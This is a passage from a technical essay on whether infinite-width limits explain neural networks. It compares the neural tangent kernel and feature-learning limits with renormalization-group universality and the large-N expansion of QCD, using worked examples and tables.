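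Kadanoff's block-spin method suggests why. It divides a grid of, for example, 81 spins into nine blocks of nine and replaces each block with one spin that points the way most of its members do. It then shrinks the new grid to the old spacing and finds interactions between the new spins that would produce the same large-scale behaviour. Repeating these steps moves the system through a space of possible interactions. Systems at their critical points that flow to the same fixed point form a universality class, and the flow near the fixed point determines β.

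This procedure identifies the irrelevant details one by one. Adding a weak interaction between next-nearest neighbours does not change β, but letting the spins rotate freely in three dimensions, instead of pointing only up or down, puts the magnet in another class. Symmetry can be easy to misjudge from data alone. Using the 1971 figures, Batterman places superfluid helium, with β = 0.359, in the same class as ordinary fluids. Physicists now assign it to a separate class because describing its order requires two numbers, rather than the one that is enough for a fluid.

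### Minimal models and Lange's objection

*Minimal Model Explanations* (Batterman and Rice, 2014) generalizes this into an account of how caricatures explain. Its main example is a lattice gas, in which particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid according to simple rules. No real fluid is like this, but when the motion is averaged over many particles, flow through a pipe has the same parabolic profile as in a real fluid, fastest in the middle and slowest at the walls.

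According to the usual account, the lattice gas model explains the behaviour of real fluids because it shares their important features: local interactions, conservation of particles and momentum, and the right symmetry. Batterman and Rice reply that listing these features doesn't explain why they are necessary for the behaviour, why the other details make no difference, or why such different systems have them in common. They think the model explains the behaviour because a renormalization argument answers these three questions.

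Lange (2015), in *On “Minimal Model Explanations”*, objects that membership in a class is symmetric. If the lattice gas explains water because both belong to the same class, then water should equally explain the lattice gas, which nobody believes. He also argues that flowing to the same fixed point is itself a shared feature, so the new account may be just a version of the old one. Finally, he denies that an explanation has to answer the three questions, because a symmetry can explain how a fluid behaves even if nobody knows why the fluid has that symmetry.

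*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* defends Batterman and Rice by taking what needs explaining to be a pattern across many systems, so neither the lattice gas nor water is supposed to explain the other. It answers the charge of collapse by arguing that a shared fixed point does not specify how accurate a model must be, whereas the accounts Batterman and Rice reject hold that a model explains because it is accurate. Batterman adds that someone who cites dimension and symmetry still has to show why those features matter and others do not. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* extends the idea beyond physics, to minimal models that belong to the same class as systems with quite different causes. But *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (2018) argues that the renormalization group cannot answer the three questions by itself.

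The defence answers Lange's point about symmetry, but if the pattern is what gets explained, a minimal model explains a particular system only after someone has shown that the system belongs to the class. Lange would ask for evidence that the system has the relevant features, and gathering it takes much the same work in practice. For neural networks, then, the philosophical disagreement matters less than whether anyone has shown that infinite and practical networks belong to the same class.

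Alexander Franklin, another of Batterman's critics, prefers a version of the renormalization group that starts from a simplified energy function for the whole class. Batterman replies that this starting point already leaves out the details whose irrelevance is in question. A similar objection applies to a theorist who assumes from the outset that a network's features are Gaussian.

### Renormalization from layer to layer

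A deep network processes its input in stages and may discard detail at each one, so it has been compared to the renormalization group. Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An Exact Mapping Between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, made the comparison precise for restricted Boltzmann machines, which learn to reproduce the probability distribution of their data. They showed that the function coupling block spins to the original spins in one of Kadanoff's schemes can be rewritten as the energy function of such a machine. They also trained a stack of these machines, with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units, on states of the two-dimensional Ising model. Units in the deeper layers came to respond to compact patches of spins, much like Kadanoff's blocks.

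This result relates two sets of formulas, but it does not provide a fixed point for trained networks or a list of perturbations that shrink. The machines also differ from the networks most people now use.

Ashworth and colleagues studied the connection by training small networks to perform the pair-averaging step. A linear network can do it exactly, with both weights equal to 1/√2. They then considered a hidden layer with the nonlinearity z + αz², first-layer weights w₀ and w₁ arranged symmetrically, and output weights w₂. The weights must satisfy 2w₂(w₀ + w₁) = √2 to transform the mean correctly, and 2w₂α(w₀ + w₁)² = 0 to keep the square of the mean out of the output. No weights satisfy both conditions unless α is zero.

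In the central limit theorem, each step multiplies every cumulant by its own fixed factor, whatever the values of the others, so the irrelevant cumulants are easy to identify. They are not as easy to identify in nonlinear networks, because a nonlinearity mixes cumulants of different orders. For example, the spread of the inputs affects the mean of the outputs.

Roberts, Yaida and Hanin's *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2022) nevertheless derives real universality classes for very wide networks with random weights. They follow the distribution of the neurons' values from one layer to the next. In the simplest case, with a single input and no bias terms, each neuron in layer ℓ receives a Gaussian input z with variance V. The next layer's variance is C times the average of φ(z)², where φ is the nonlinearity and C is the width times the variance of the weights.

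For the common ReLU nonlinearity, which sets negative values to zero, that average is V/2. Choosing C = 2 therefore keeps the variance constant at any depth, which puts ReLU in a different class from the hyperbolic tangent and the sine. With C = 1, expanding the hyperbolic tangent for small z gives V → V − 2V², so the variance falls roughly as 1/(2ℓ). The same expansion for the sine gives V → V − V², so the variance falls roughly as 1/ℓ. Both variances fall with the same power of ℓ but have different constants in front, just as water and carbon dioxide have the same β but different critical temperatures.

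Here the theory explains which details matter and why. Smooth odd functions that flatten away from zero share the 1/ℓ decay because only the first two terms of their expansion affect it. But the classification concerns networks at the start of training. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin treat training through corrections in powers of 1/width, and the size of those corrections is a separate question.

### Gaussian universality and a large gradient step

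Theorists have also proved universality for a simple kind of training. In a random-feature model, the first-layer weights keep their random starting values, and training adjusts only the output layer. Each feature has the form φ(w·x), where w is a random weight vector and x is the input. Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, analysed such models with Gaussian inputs and odd nonlinearities under proportional asymptotics, meaning that the numbers of examples, input dimensions and features grow together at fixed ratios. They proved that the training and test errors approach those of a model with the much simpler features

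μ₁(w·x) + μ₂ξ

where ξ is independent Gaussian noise. With w·x scaled to unit variance, the hyperbolic tangent has μ₁ = 0.61 and μ₂ = 0.17. Any other odd nonlinearity that meets the theorem's conditions and has the same two numbers leads to the same errors, however different its graph looks.

This comes closer to the standard of physics than the Boltzmann-machine mapping does, because the theorem specifies which properties of the nonlinearity matter. It also shows that when the number of examples is proportional to the input dimension, these models can learn only the linear part of the target, because the nonlinear part of each feature acts as noise.

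Ba, Erdogdu, Suzuki and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, asked what happens if the first layer takes one gradient step before the output layer is trained. After a small step, the features improve, but the Gaussian description still holds and the model cannot beat the best linear predictor. After a sufficiently large step, whose size grows with the width, the Gaussian description fails and the model can beat the best linear predictor on some targets.

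Gaussian universality fails here for the same reason that the central limit theorem fails at a critical point. Random weight vectors point in unrelated directions, so their contributions average out, but a gradient step pushes all of them in nearly the same direction, which depends on the target. If the step is large, every feature responds nonlinearly to the same property of the input, and summing over features no longer averages out that response. Gaussian universality therefore holds for frozen or slightly adjusted features but fails in a setting where feature learning brings a clear advantage. This counts against extending it from random features to trained networks without further proof.

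### Do trained networks learn the same representations?

For fully trained networks, most of the evidence is experimental. Simon and colleagues list representations common to different models as one of the universal phenomena of deep learning and compare them to critical phenomena in physics. They consider it an open question in what sense such models learn similar representations.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks converge on a shared representation as they improve. It compares vision models with language models by measuring how much two models agree on which items are nearest neighbours. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but even the highest score was about 0.16, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement.

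The choice of similarity score can produce some apparent convergence by itself. Linear centred kernel alignment, a common score, compares the overall geometry of two representations and runs from 0 to 1. If two networks, each with d neurons, assign unrelated random values to m inputs, the expected score is close to d/(m + d). With 1,000 inputs, it is 0.09 for 100 neurons and 0.5 for 1,000 neurons. Larger models will therefore look more alike unless researchers correct for size.

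*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes such a correction by comparing each score with the scores that shuffled data produce. Most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are neighbours remained. So the evidence that different networks converge in general is much weaker than the evidence that they converge on which inputs are neighbours.

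In physics, the flow near a fixed point determines which quantities should agree and which may differ. Researchers who compare representations have no such flow, so they have to choose a score first and then look for agreement. Shared training data could also explain the agreement, in which case it would be little evidence that the details of a network are irrelevant.

### Testing for different classes

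One can carry out the physicists' analysis in full, including training, for the linear model with one input. At Karkada's exponent r, training multiplies the model's kernel by √(1 + g), where g = n^(2r−1). Doubling the width multiplies g by 2^(2r−1), and this factor has the same role as the factors for skewness and kurtosis.

| Exponent r | Factor for g at each doubling of width | Fraction of g left after five doublings |
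|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard kernel scaling) | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 (feature learning) | 1 | 1 |

For every r below ½, g is irrelevant and the network flows to the kernel limit. At r = ½, g is marginal, so it still affects the behaviour of the infinite network. The kernel limit and the feature-learning limit therefore belong to different classes in this model.

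The model also shows which features of the starting weights matter. In the feature-learning case, if the weights are drawn independently from any distribution with mean zero and mean square 1, then by the law of large numbers a very wide network starts with an output near 0 and K near 2. Its kernel grows by 41% whether the distribution is a bell curve or a pair of spikes. But raising the mean square from 1 to 4 cuts the growth to 3%, and extra width does not restore it. Because the amount of feature learning varies continuously with the mean square, which the designer chooses, "the feature-learning limit" is a family of limits, whereas β is the same for every material in the Ising magnet's class.

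Nobody has an equally complete account for deep nonlinear networks trained on natural data. The Discretization Hypothesis needs one to explain why finite width is an irrelevant detail, and the random-feature theorems cover too little of training to provide it.

Experiments could still show that practical networks lie outside the kernel class. Researchers would have to widen a network under the parametrization that practitioners use and measure how much its kernel changes during training. If the change levelled off at a positive value as width grew, instead of shrinking towards zero, that would count against the kernel class. The range of widths must be large, because with r = 0.4, going from 256 to 8,192 neurons (five doublings) only halves g. Over a shorter range, researchers could mistake a slow flow towards the kernel limit for no flow.

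Both scalings of the toy model bring the output to exactly 1, so a changing kernel does not show that universality fails for every quantity. The learning curve is a stricter test. In the kernel limit of the toy model, the error decays at a constant rate, while in the feature-learning limit the rate rises by 41% between the start and the end of training. Members of a universality class may differ by a rescaling of their variables, but rescaling time multiplies the early and late rates by the same number, so it cannot turn one curve into the other. If the learning curves of practical networks differed from their kernel predictions in this way, and the difference persisted as the networks grew wider, universality could not justify using the kernel limit to explain those curves.

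## The view that a limit is the first term of an expansion

A limit can be useful even when the details it leaves out do matter, as long as someone can calculate how much. On this view, the infinite system is the first term of a series, and the later terms, called corrections, account for the finite size of the real system. The linear model with one input gives a simple example. In the kernel scaling, its kernel starts at 2 and ends training at √(4 + 4/n), which expands as

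2 + 1/n − 1/(4n²) + …

The infinite network gives a value of 2. For a network of a hundred neurons, adding the first correction gives 2.01, which is too high by only 0.000025. The correction accounts for the change in the finite network's features, which are frozen in the infinite network. Batterman calls this kind of idealization controllable.

On this view, the limit can be unrealistic as long as the corrections to it can be computed and are small at the size of the real system. Particle physicists have relied on such an expansion for fifty years in quantum chromodynamics, where the number of colors is treated as large but is actually 3.

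### Finding something to expand in

Protons and neutrons consist of quarks, which interact by exchanging particles called gluons. In quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of these interactions, every quark carries one of three kinds of charge, known as colours. Physicists often approach a difficult theory by expanding in the strength of its interaction. Witten (1980), in *Quarks, atoms, and the 1/N expansion*, explains why this approach cannot predict the masses of particles in QCD. The strength depends on the energy at which it is measured, so choosing a different value only changes the overall scale of energies. QCD therefore has no obvious small number to expand in.

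Hydrogen has the same problem, because the electron's charge only sets the scale of the atom's energies. Witten's remedy is to find a hidden parameter, a number usually treated as fixed that can be varied mathematically. Kenneth Wilson and Michael Fisher had already done this for critical points, which are simple in four dimensions, by expanding in the difference between four and the actual number of dimensions. For atoms, Witten lets the number of dimensions N go to infinity. The electron then behaves as if its mass were proportional to N², so its quantum fluctuations become negligible and it sits at the bottom of an energy well.

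The exact binding energy of hydrogen in N dimensions is proportional to 1/(N − 1)², which expands as

(1/N²)(1 + 2/N + 3/N² + …)

The expansion works for hydrogen, but its first term alone is a poor estimate. At N = 3, the first term gives 44% of the true energy, two terms give 74%, and three terms give 89%. For helium, the first term gives 42% of the measured value, and Witten reports that nobody knew how much the later terms would help.

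### How the number of colours sorts the diagrams

't Hooft (1974), in *A Planar Diagram Theory for Strong Interactions*, used the number of colours, N, as the hidden parameter for QCD. Calculations in such a theory add up Feynman diagrams, in which lines represent particles and vertices represent interactions. A three-line vertex contributes a factor of g, the strength of the interaction, and a four-line vertex contributes g². A gluon carries two colour labels, so 't Hooft drew it as a double line, one line for each label. Whenever one of these lines closes into a loop, summing over its possible colours contributes a factor of N.

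He then turned each diagram into a surface by filling every colour loop and every quark loop with a patch. Suppose the surface has F patches, P particle lines and V vertices, and that L of the patches fill quark loops. The diagram is then proportional to g^(2P−2V) N^(F−L). A theorem of Euler's says that F − P + V = 2 − 2H, where H counts holes like the one in a doughnut. Substituting this gives

(g²N)^(P−V) × N^(2−2H−L)

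As N goes to infinity with g²N fixed, the first factor does not depend on N, so the second determines which diagrams matter. The largest contributions come from planar diagrams, which one can draw on a sheet of paper without crossing lines. Each hole multiplies a diagram's contribution by 1/N², and each additional quark loop multiplies it by 1/N. Without quark loops, the corrections therefore come in powers of 1/N², which is 1/9 in nature.

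The result depends on holding g²N fixed. If g stayed fixed instead, diagrams with more vertices would grow faster with N, and the theory would have no sensible limit. If g² shrank faster than 1/N, the first factor would go to zero for every diagram with interactions, leaving only particles that don't interact. With g²N fixed, planar diagrams with any number of vertices remain, so quarks and gluons still interact at infinite N.

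### Whether one third is small

't Hooft thought the expansion might be reasonable even though N is not very big. *Phenomenology of Large N_c QCD* recounts a joke Witten made in its defense. Calculations in quantum electrodynamics are famously accurate, and physicists usually give the strength of its interaction as e²/4π, or about 1/137. But this makes the charge e about 0.3, which is close to the value of 1/N in QCD, 1/3.

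The usefulness of a series depends on its coefficients as well as its parameter. The electromagnetic series contains only even powers of e, which come with small numerical factors, while the coefficients for hydrogen in N dimensions are 2, 3, 4 and so on. Most of the coefficients for QCD are unknown, so the argument establishes only that 1/3 could be small enough. Whether it is small enough for a given quantity has to be judged by comparing the results with experiments and computer simulations.

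The 1/N expansion has a mixed record. *The First Thirty Years of Large-N Gauge Theory* puts the expected error of the leading term at about 10–15%. The estimate is based on mesons, particles made of a quark and an antiquark, which become stable at infinite N and decay fairly slowly in nature. 't Hooft had called the expansion "extremely delicate" for baryons, such as protons, which contain three quarks. Yet *Baryons from Quarks in the 1/N Expansion* later used it to derive relations from an older model of baryons, with corrections generally of order 1/N.

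The infinite-N limit is less successful for the η′ meson. If quarks had no mass, the meson would be massless at infinite N, but the real particle is slightly heavier than a proton. Veneziano proposed a different limit, in which the number of quark types grows with the number of colours, so quark loops remain important. *Theta dependence of SU(N) gauge theories* (2008) credits this limit with explaining some low-energy behaviour better, although 't Hooft's limit is simpler.

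The limit has not made QCD solvable either. As the number of vertices increases, the number of planar diagrams grows much more slowly than the total number of diagrams, but *The Evolution of Quantum Field Theory, From QED to Grand Unification* (2015) says that known techniques still cannot sum the planar diagrams exactly. In *50 Years of Quantum Chromodynamics* (2022), Tom Cohen calls direct calculation by this route an elusive dream and describes the expansion as a qualitative and occasionally semi-quantitative tool.

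### The same counting for neural networks

In *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, Dyer and Gur-Ari adapted 't Hooft's method to neural networks. Consider the linear model with one input again, but draw its weights independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1:

f = (1/√n) Σ aᵢwᵢ

Suppose we want the average of f⁴ over random weights. We draw four vertices, one for each copy of f, and connect them in pairs, once for the a weights and once for the w weights. There are three ways to pair four vertices, so there are nine diagrams. Each vertex contributes 1/√n, and each closed loop contributes n because it represents a sum over neurons. In three diagrams, both sets of weights are paired in the same way, which makes two loops and a contribution of 1. The other six have one loop and contribute 1/n each. The average is therefore

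3 + 6/n

A Gaussian with variance 1 would give exactly 3. The infinite network is Gaussian, and the term 6/n measures how far a finite network departs from it.

In deeper networks, a weight between two hidden layers has a label for the neuron at each end, much as a gluon has two colours, so the diagrams again need double lines. Dyer and Gur-Ari give a general rule that limits how fast averages of the output and its derivatives can grow with width, or how slowly they can shrink. They proved it for linear networks and a few nonlinear cases, and conjectured that it holds more generally. It held in experiments with widths from 128 to 8,192, although some averages shrank faster than the rule requires. The rule gives the power of n but not the coefficient, so it doesn't determine how wide a network must be for a correction to be negligible. *Asymptotics of Wide Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020)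 extends the diagrams to other types of layer.

To calculate how corrections affect training, one needs to know how the kernel changes. Huang and Yau's neural tangent hierarchy, which overlaps with Dyer and Gur-Ari's equations, is a chain of equations for this purpose. The kernel K determines how fast the output changes. A third quantity, O₃, determines how fast K changes, a fourth determines how fast O₃ changes, and so on without end. The chain becomes useful if one can cut it off. In the kernel scaling of the one-input model,

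O₃ = 4s/n, O₄ = 4K/n and O₅ = 16s/n²

where s is the output. Since O₅ is of order 1/n², ignoring it and everything after it still gives the correct change of the kernel to order 1/n. Dyer and Gur-Ari's rule leads to the same cut for deeper networks.

More recent work calculates the coefficients of the expansion as well as the powers. In *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025) devised diagram rules for the NTK and calculated its first correction numerically. At the fourth layer of a network with a smooth nonlinearity, the corrected value closely matched the average over 100,000 random networks at widths above about 20. That is impressive for an expansion around infinite width, but the comparison covers only averages over untrained networks. At a width of 20, the kernel of a single random network typically differs from the average by about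 a fifth. *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models* (2026) applies similar methods to training error and the generalization gap, but in models whose features are frozen by design.

### Depth divided by width

In a deep network, corrections of order 1/n accumulate from layer to layer, so they can matter even at a width n of a thousand. One example is a random linear network, in which each of the L layers multiplies a vector of n numbers by a random n × n matrix. The matrix entries are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1/n, and the input is a vector of length 1.

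After one layer, the squared length of the vector is a sum of n squared Gaussians, and its average is 1. To find the average of its square, multiply out the sum. It contains n fourth powers, which average 3/n² each, and n(n − 1) products of two different squares, which average 1/n² each. The total is 1 + 2/n. Since the layers are independent, their factors multiply. After L layers, the second moment of the squared output length, divided by the square of its mean, is

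(1 + 2/n)^L

which is close to e^(2L/n) for wide networks. A value of 1 would mean that every random network produces an output of the same length.

| Width n | Depth L | L/n | Exact value | Estimate from the first correction, 1 + 2L/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 1.22 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.22 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 7.2 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 7.4 | 3 |

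How close a network is to the limit depends on the ratio of depth to width, L/n, and not on width alone. A network with a thousand neurons per layer is very close to the limit at depth 10 but far from it at depth 1,000. The ratio also determines whether the first correction is enough. When L/n is 1, the corrected estimate of 3 is less than half the true value, and an accurate estimate would need many more terms.

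The average squared length is exactly 1 at every width and depth, so it shows no finite-width effect. At n = L = 100, a typical network's squared length is only about 0.37, and rare networks with very large outputs bring the average up to 1. Guillen and colleagues prove a related result for ReLU networks: the average NTK of an input with itself has no finite-width correction of any order. This does not imply that individual networks are close to the limit. For a ReLU network with suitably scaled weights, the factor per layer in the example above becomes 1 + 5/n, so the spread grows faster.

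Roberts, Yaida and Hanin build *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* around this ratio because they find that the leading corrections are proportional to L/n. If the width goes to infinity at fixed depth, L/n goes to zero, so in their view the infinite network behaves as if it were not deep. The example above does not directly apply to the many current networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Simon and colleagues list the ratio of width to depth as a relevant quantity for networks without such connections. For residual networks, they describe separate infinite-depth limits that depend on how strongly the designer scales down each layer's contribution.

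### Whether corrections can restore feature learning

The kernel limit has no feature learning, so Roberts, Yaida and Hanin have to obtain it from the corrections. At order L/n, the neurons' values depend on one another and the representations change with the data. To the charge that the kernel limit leaves out the essence of deep learning, they reply that the first correction restores it. They also argue that useful networks should have a small but nonzero L/n. If L/n is too close to zero, the network hardly learns features, and if it is too large, the behaviour varies wildly between random initializations. They argue that the first correction captures the essentials in the range between.

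Their reply works for networks that really are close to the kernel limit. Whether it covers stronger feature learning is easy to test in the one-input model. With target y and output multiplier c, repeating the earlier calculation shows that training multiplies the kernel by

√(1 + ε), where ε = y²/(nc)²

The kernel limit is ε = 0, and expanding around it gives 1 + ε/2 − ε²/8 + ε³/16 − 5ε⁴/128 + …. In the kernel scaling, c = 1/√n, so ε = y²/n, which is small in a wide network unless the target is very large. In the feature-learning scaling, c = 1/n, so ε = y² at every width.

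| Terms included | Kernel scaling, n = 100, y = 1 (ε = 0.01) | Feature-learning scaling, y = 1 (ε = 1) | Feature-learning scaling, y = 2 (ε = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.005 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.005 | 1.375 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.005 | 1.438 | 5 |
| 5 | 1.005 | 1.398 | −5 |
| Exact | 1.005 | 1.414 | 2.236 |

In the first case, a single correction is enough. In the second, the series approaches the right answer slowly. In the third, it diverges, and with five terms it gives a negative factor, which is impossible because the kernel is a sum of squares. Making the network wider does not help, because ε does not depend on the width. Perturbing around the kernel limit can therefore describe weak feature learning, but in this model it fails once ε exceeds 1. Another way of summing the series might give the right answer here, where every term is known, but for a deep nonlinear network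 theorists usually have only the first correction.

The comparison with QCD also weakens the case for the kernel limit. 't Hooft shrinks the interaction strength just slowly enough that the leading term remains an interacting theory, which physicists believe confines quarks inside larger particles. His corrections adjust a theory that already has the phenomenon of interest. In the kernel scaling, ε shrinks as 1/n, which resembles letting g²N go to zero. The leading term then corresponds to a free theory, and the whole phenomenon has to come from the corrections.

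Holding nc fixed as the width grows is the closer counterpart of 't Hooft's scaling. If c = 1/(γ₀n), then ε = γ₀²y², where γ₀ is Pehlevan and Bordelon's adjustable parameter. Like g²N, γ₀ sets the strength of the interaction, and the theorist holds it fixed while the number of components goes to infinity. The maximal update parametrization applies the same idea to every layer of a deep network. The two limits also simplify in a similar way. According to the textbook chapter *multicolor qcd*, averages of products of observable quantities factorize at large N, which means these quantities stop fluctuating even though quarks and gluons still interact. In a feature-learning limit, the kernel likewise stops varying between random initializations, while the neurons continue to influence one another through the error they share.

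Because the kernel limit lacks feature learning, Simon and colleagues conclude that it is probably not the right infinite-width limit to study. Theorists can still use an expansion by calculating finite-width corrections around a feature-learning limit instead. Bordelon and Pehlevan did this in 2023 and found that the variance of the kernels and predictions between random initializations is of order 1/n. The first term of this expansion is harder to calculate, because the feature-learning limit of a deep nonlinear network generally leads to coupled equations that researchers must solve numerically, whereas the kernel limit reduces training to kernel regression.

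## The rise of kernel-limit research and the charge that it studied the wrong regime

Theorists took up the kernel limit because they hoped it would explain two puzzles about large networks. The loss is not a convex function of the weights, so gradient descent could get stuck at a poor local minimum, yet it usually brings the training loss close to zero. Large networks can also memorize random labels, yet they do well on new examples after training on correct labels. In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler noted that kernel methods share both of these last properties. If wide networks behaved like kernel methods, decades of results about kernels would apply to deep learning.

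### The theorems of 2018 and 2019

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved that, in their infinite-width limit, the NTK stays constant during training and depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights. For squared error, a constant kernel makes the network's error a sum of patterns that shrink independently, each at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue under the kernel. A pattern with an eigenvalue a hundred times smaller therefore takes a hundred times as long to learn. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler saw this as a reason to stop training early, before the network overfits. In a remark, they also noted a property that critics later attacked, that each hidden neuron changes less as the width grows. They added that the neurons' combined change still lets the lower layers contribute to learning.

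Simon Du and colleagues soon proved that gradient descent can bring the training loss of a sufficiently wide network to zero, and Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, Yuanzhi Li and Zhao Song did the same for deep networks. The core of such a proof uses e, the list of errors on the training examples, and λ, the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of kernel values between those examples. At any width, the length of e shrinks at a rate of at least ηλ, where η is the learning rate, so the loss goes to zero if λ stays above some positive number. The weights travel a distance of at most |e₀|/√λ, where e₀ is the initial error. In a wide enough network, the kernel hardly changes over that distance, so λ stays above half its initial value.

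The bound on the distance assumes that λ stays large, but this does not make the argument circular. λ can drop only after the weights have travelled too far, which they can do only after λ has dropped, so neither happens.

The required width grows with the number of examples, because more examples make the initial error larger and tend to make λ smaller. In *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023), Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi cite a proof for natural gradient descent, a method that adjusts each step for how strongly different weight changes affect the output. Like the gradient-descent proofs that Huang and Yau cite, the proof requires a width on the order of the fourth power of the number of examples. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images, and 50,000⁴ is about 6 × 10¹⁸ neurons in one layer. The full condition also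 divides by the fourth power of λ and the cube of the allowed probability of failure, which usually makes the required width even larger. Wenger and colleagues also cite a result that needs a width only about equal to the number of examples, provided training stops early enough.

Other researchers tested the limit on real data. Lee, Xiao and colleagues, who had written out the solution for a constant kernel, reported that the linear approximation agreed closely with networks of practical size. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019), found an efficient way to compute the exact kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Their kernel classified 77.4% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. This was 10 percentage points better than earlier kernels of this type and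 only 6 points worse than the corresponding finite network without extras such as batch normalization.

These results raised broad hopes for the NTK. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) lists attempts to use it to predict how well and how fast networks learn, to explain which functions they favour, and to design new classifiers. A large theoretical literature followed, and *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) still called NTK theory one of the most successful tools for analysing training and generalization.

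### Three charges that need different evidence

Critics have made three charges against this research: that its theorems are false of real networks, that the theorems are true but explain nothing, and that theorists should have spent their effort elsewhere. People often conflate these charges, although none implies the others.

The charge that the theorems are false of real networks means that real networks are too far from the limit for its predictions to hold, which researchers can test by measurement. Nobody has claimed that the theorems contain mathematical errors. Whether the theorems explain nothing, as some charge, depends on what needs explaining. *Mathematical Models of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020) makes the narrower claim that NTK theory "completely fails to explain the benefit of feature learning". This could be true even if the theory correctly predicted how fast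 the training loss falls. Showing that the effort was misallocated would require comparing what kernel research achieved with what theorists could have done instead.

### Making a network lazy without making it wide

The first prominent criticism came within months of the original theorem. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) argued that lazy training comes from the scale of a model's output and has no special connection to neural networks or to width.

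Their reasoning applies to almost any model with adjustable parameters. To remove an error of size |f₀ − y|, the parameters must move a distance of roughly |f₀ − y|/‖∇f‖, where ‖∇f‖ is the size of the gradient. Over that distance, the gradient changes by about ‖∇²f‖ times the distance, where ‖∇²f‖ measures the curvature of the model. The relative change of the gradient is therefore about

κ = |f₀ − y| · ‖∇²f‖ / ‖∇f‖²

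If κ is much smaller than 1, the linear approximation holds and training is lazy. Multiplying the model's output by α, while keeping the initial output at zero, increases both the gradient and the curvature by a factor of α, so κ shrinks by a factor of α. A large enough α therefore makes training lazy for a model of any size.

In the linear model with one input, κ = y/(2nc), so 4κ² is the ε that determines how much the kernel grows. With y = 1, the kernel grows by 0.005% both for ten neurons with c = 10 and for ten thousand neurons with c = 1/√n, so the two networks are equally lazy.

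Chizat and colleagues then tested whether laziness helps. In one experiment, they trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to imitate one with three, using 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions. As they made training lazier by increasing the spread of the initial weights, the test loss rose and levelled off at exactly the linearized model's loss. The lazy networks did worse even when training was stopped at the best moment. In another experiment, they varied the width n and found that wide networks generalized poorly with an output multiplier of 1/√n but well with 1/n.

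They also trained VGG-11, a convolutional network then in common use, on CIFAR-10 at values of α from 1 to ten million. As α increased, accuracy dropped and then leveled off. At large α, nearly all neurons responded to the same inputs after training as before it, a sign that the network had become effectively linear in its weights. To give lazy training a better chance of performing well, they repeated the test with networks that had seven or eight times as many channels, the convolutional equivalent of neurons per layer.

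| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, widened, standard training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| ResNet-18, widened, standard training | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| VGG-11, widened, linearized | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-18, widened, linearized | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Linear method on random features | not given | 84.2% |
| Linear method on hand-designed features | not given | 82.3% |

The linearized networks did worse than linear methods that involved no network training. This is good evidence that VGG-11 and ResNet-18, as normally trained, were not in the kernel regime. It is weaker evidence about how much fixed features can achieve, because the linearized networks failed to fit even their training data. Chizat and colleagues blame this on poor conditioning, meaning that some patterns have such small eigenvalues that gradient descent hardly learns them. They acknowledge that the architecture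 Arora and colleagues designed avoids the problem and reaches 77.4%. So the gap of about 30 points in the table reflects both the limits of fixed features and slow optimization.

Chizat and colleagues claimed only that the networks that perform well are far from the lazy limit. They did not deny that very wide networks with standard initialization become lazy.

### Why fixed features need more examples

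Theorists also found tasks on which the kernel limit must do badly, no matter how wide the network is or how long it trains. *Identifying good directions to escape the NTK regime* (2022) summarizes work showing that the NTK has no advantage over kernels built from polynomials, and that it cannot exploit the fact that a target depends on only a few directions in the input. Ghorbani, Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari proved influential results of this type, which can be explained by a counting argument.

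Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions and the target output depends on only one hidden direction u, for example through the square of the input's component along u. In a fully connected network with Gaussian initial weights, the weight distribution is the same in every direction. The network's kernel therefore depends only on the angle between two inputs and cannot give u more weight than any other direction.

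Kernel regression on m examples predicts with a weighted sum of the m functions K(x, x₁), …, K(x, xₘ). The training labels determine the weights, but the functions depend only on the inputs, so the predictor lies in the same m-dimensional space of functions whatever the labels are.

That space is small compared with the range of possible targets. In 100 dimensions, the quadratic functions on the sphere with mean zero form a 5,049-dimensional space, and the possible targets are spread evenly across its dimensions as u varies. A space spanned by m functions chosen without knowledge of u can therefore capture, on average, at most a fraction m/5,049 of the target's variance. Since neither the kernel nor the input distribution favours any direction, the same bound applies to every u. The same argument works for higher powers once we subtract the part of the target that lower powers can express.

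| Degree of the target | Independent patterns in 100 dimensions | Most a kernel can capture with 1,000 examples | Examples needed before 90% is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100% | 90 |
| 2 | 5,049 | 20% | 4,500 |
| 3 | 171,600 | 0.6% | 154,000 |
| 4 | 4,416,225 | 0.02% | 4 million |

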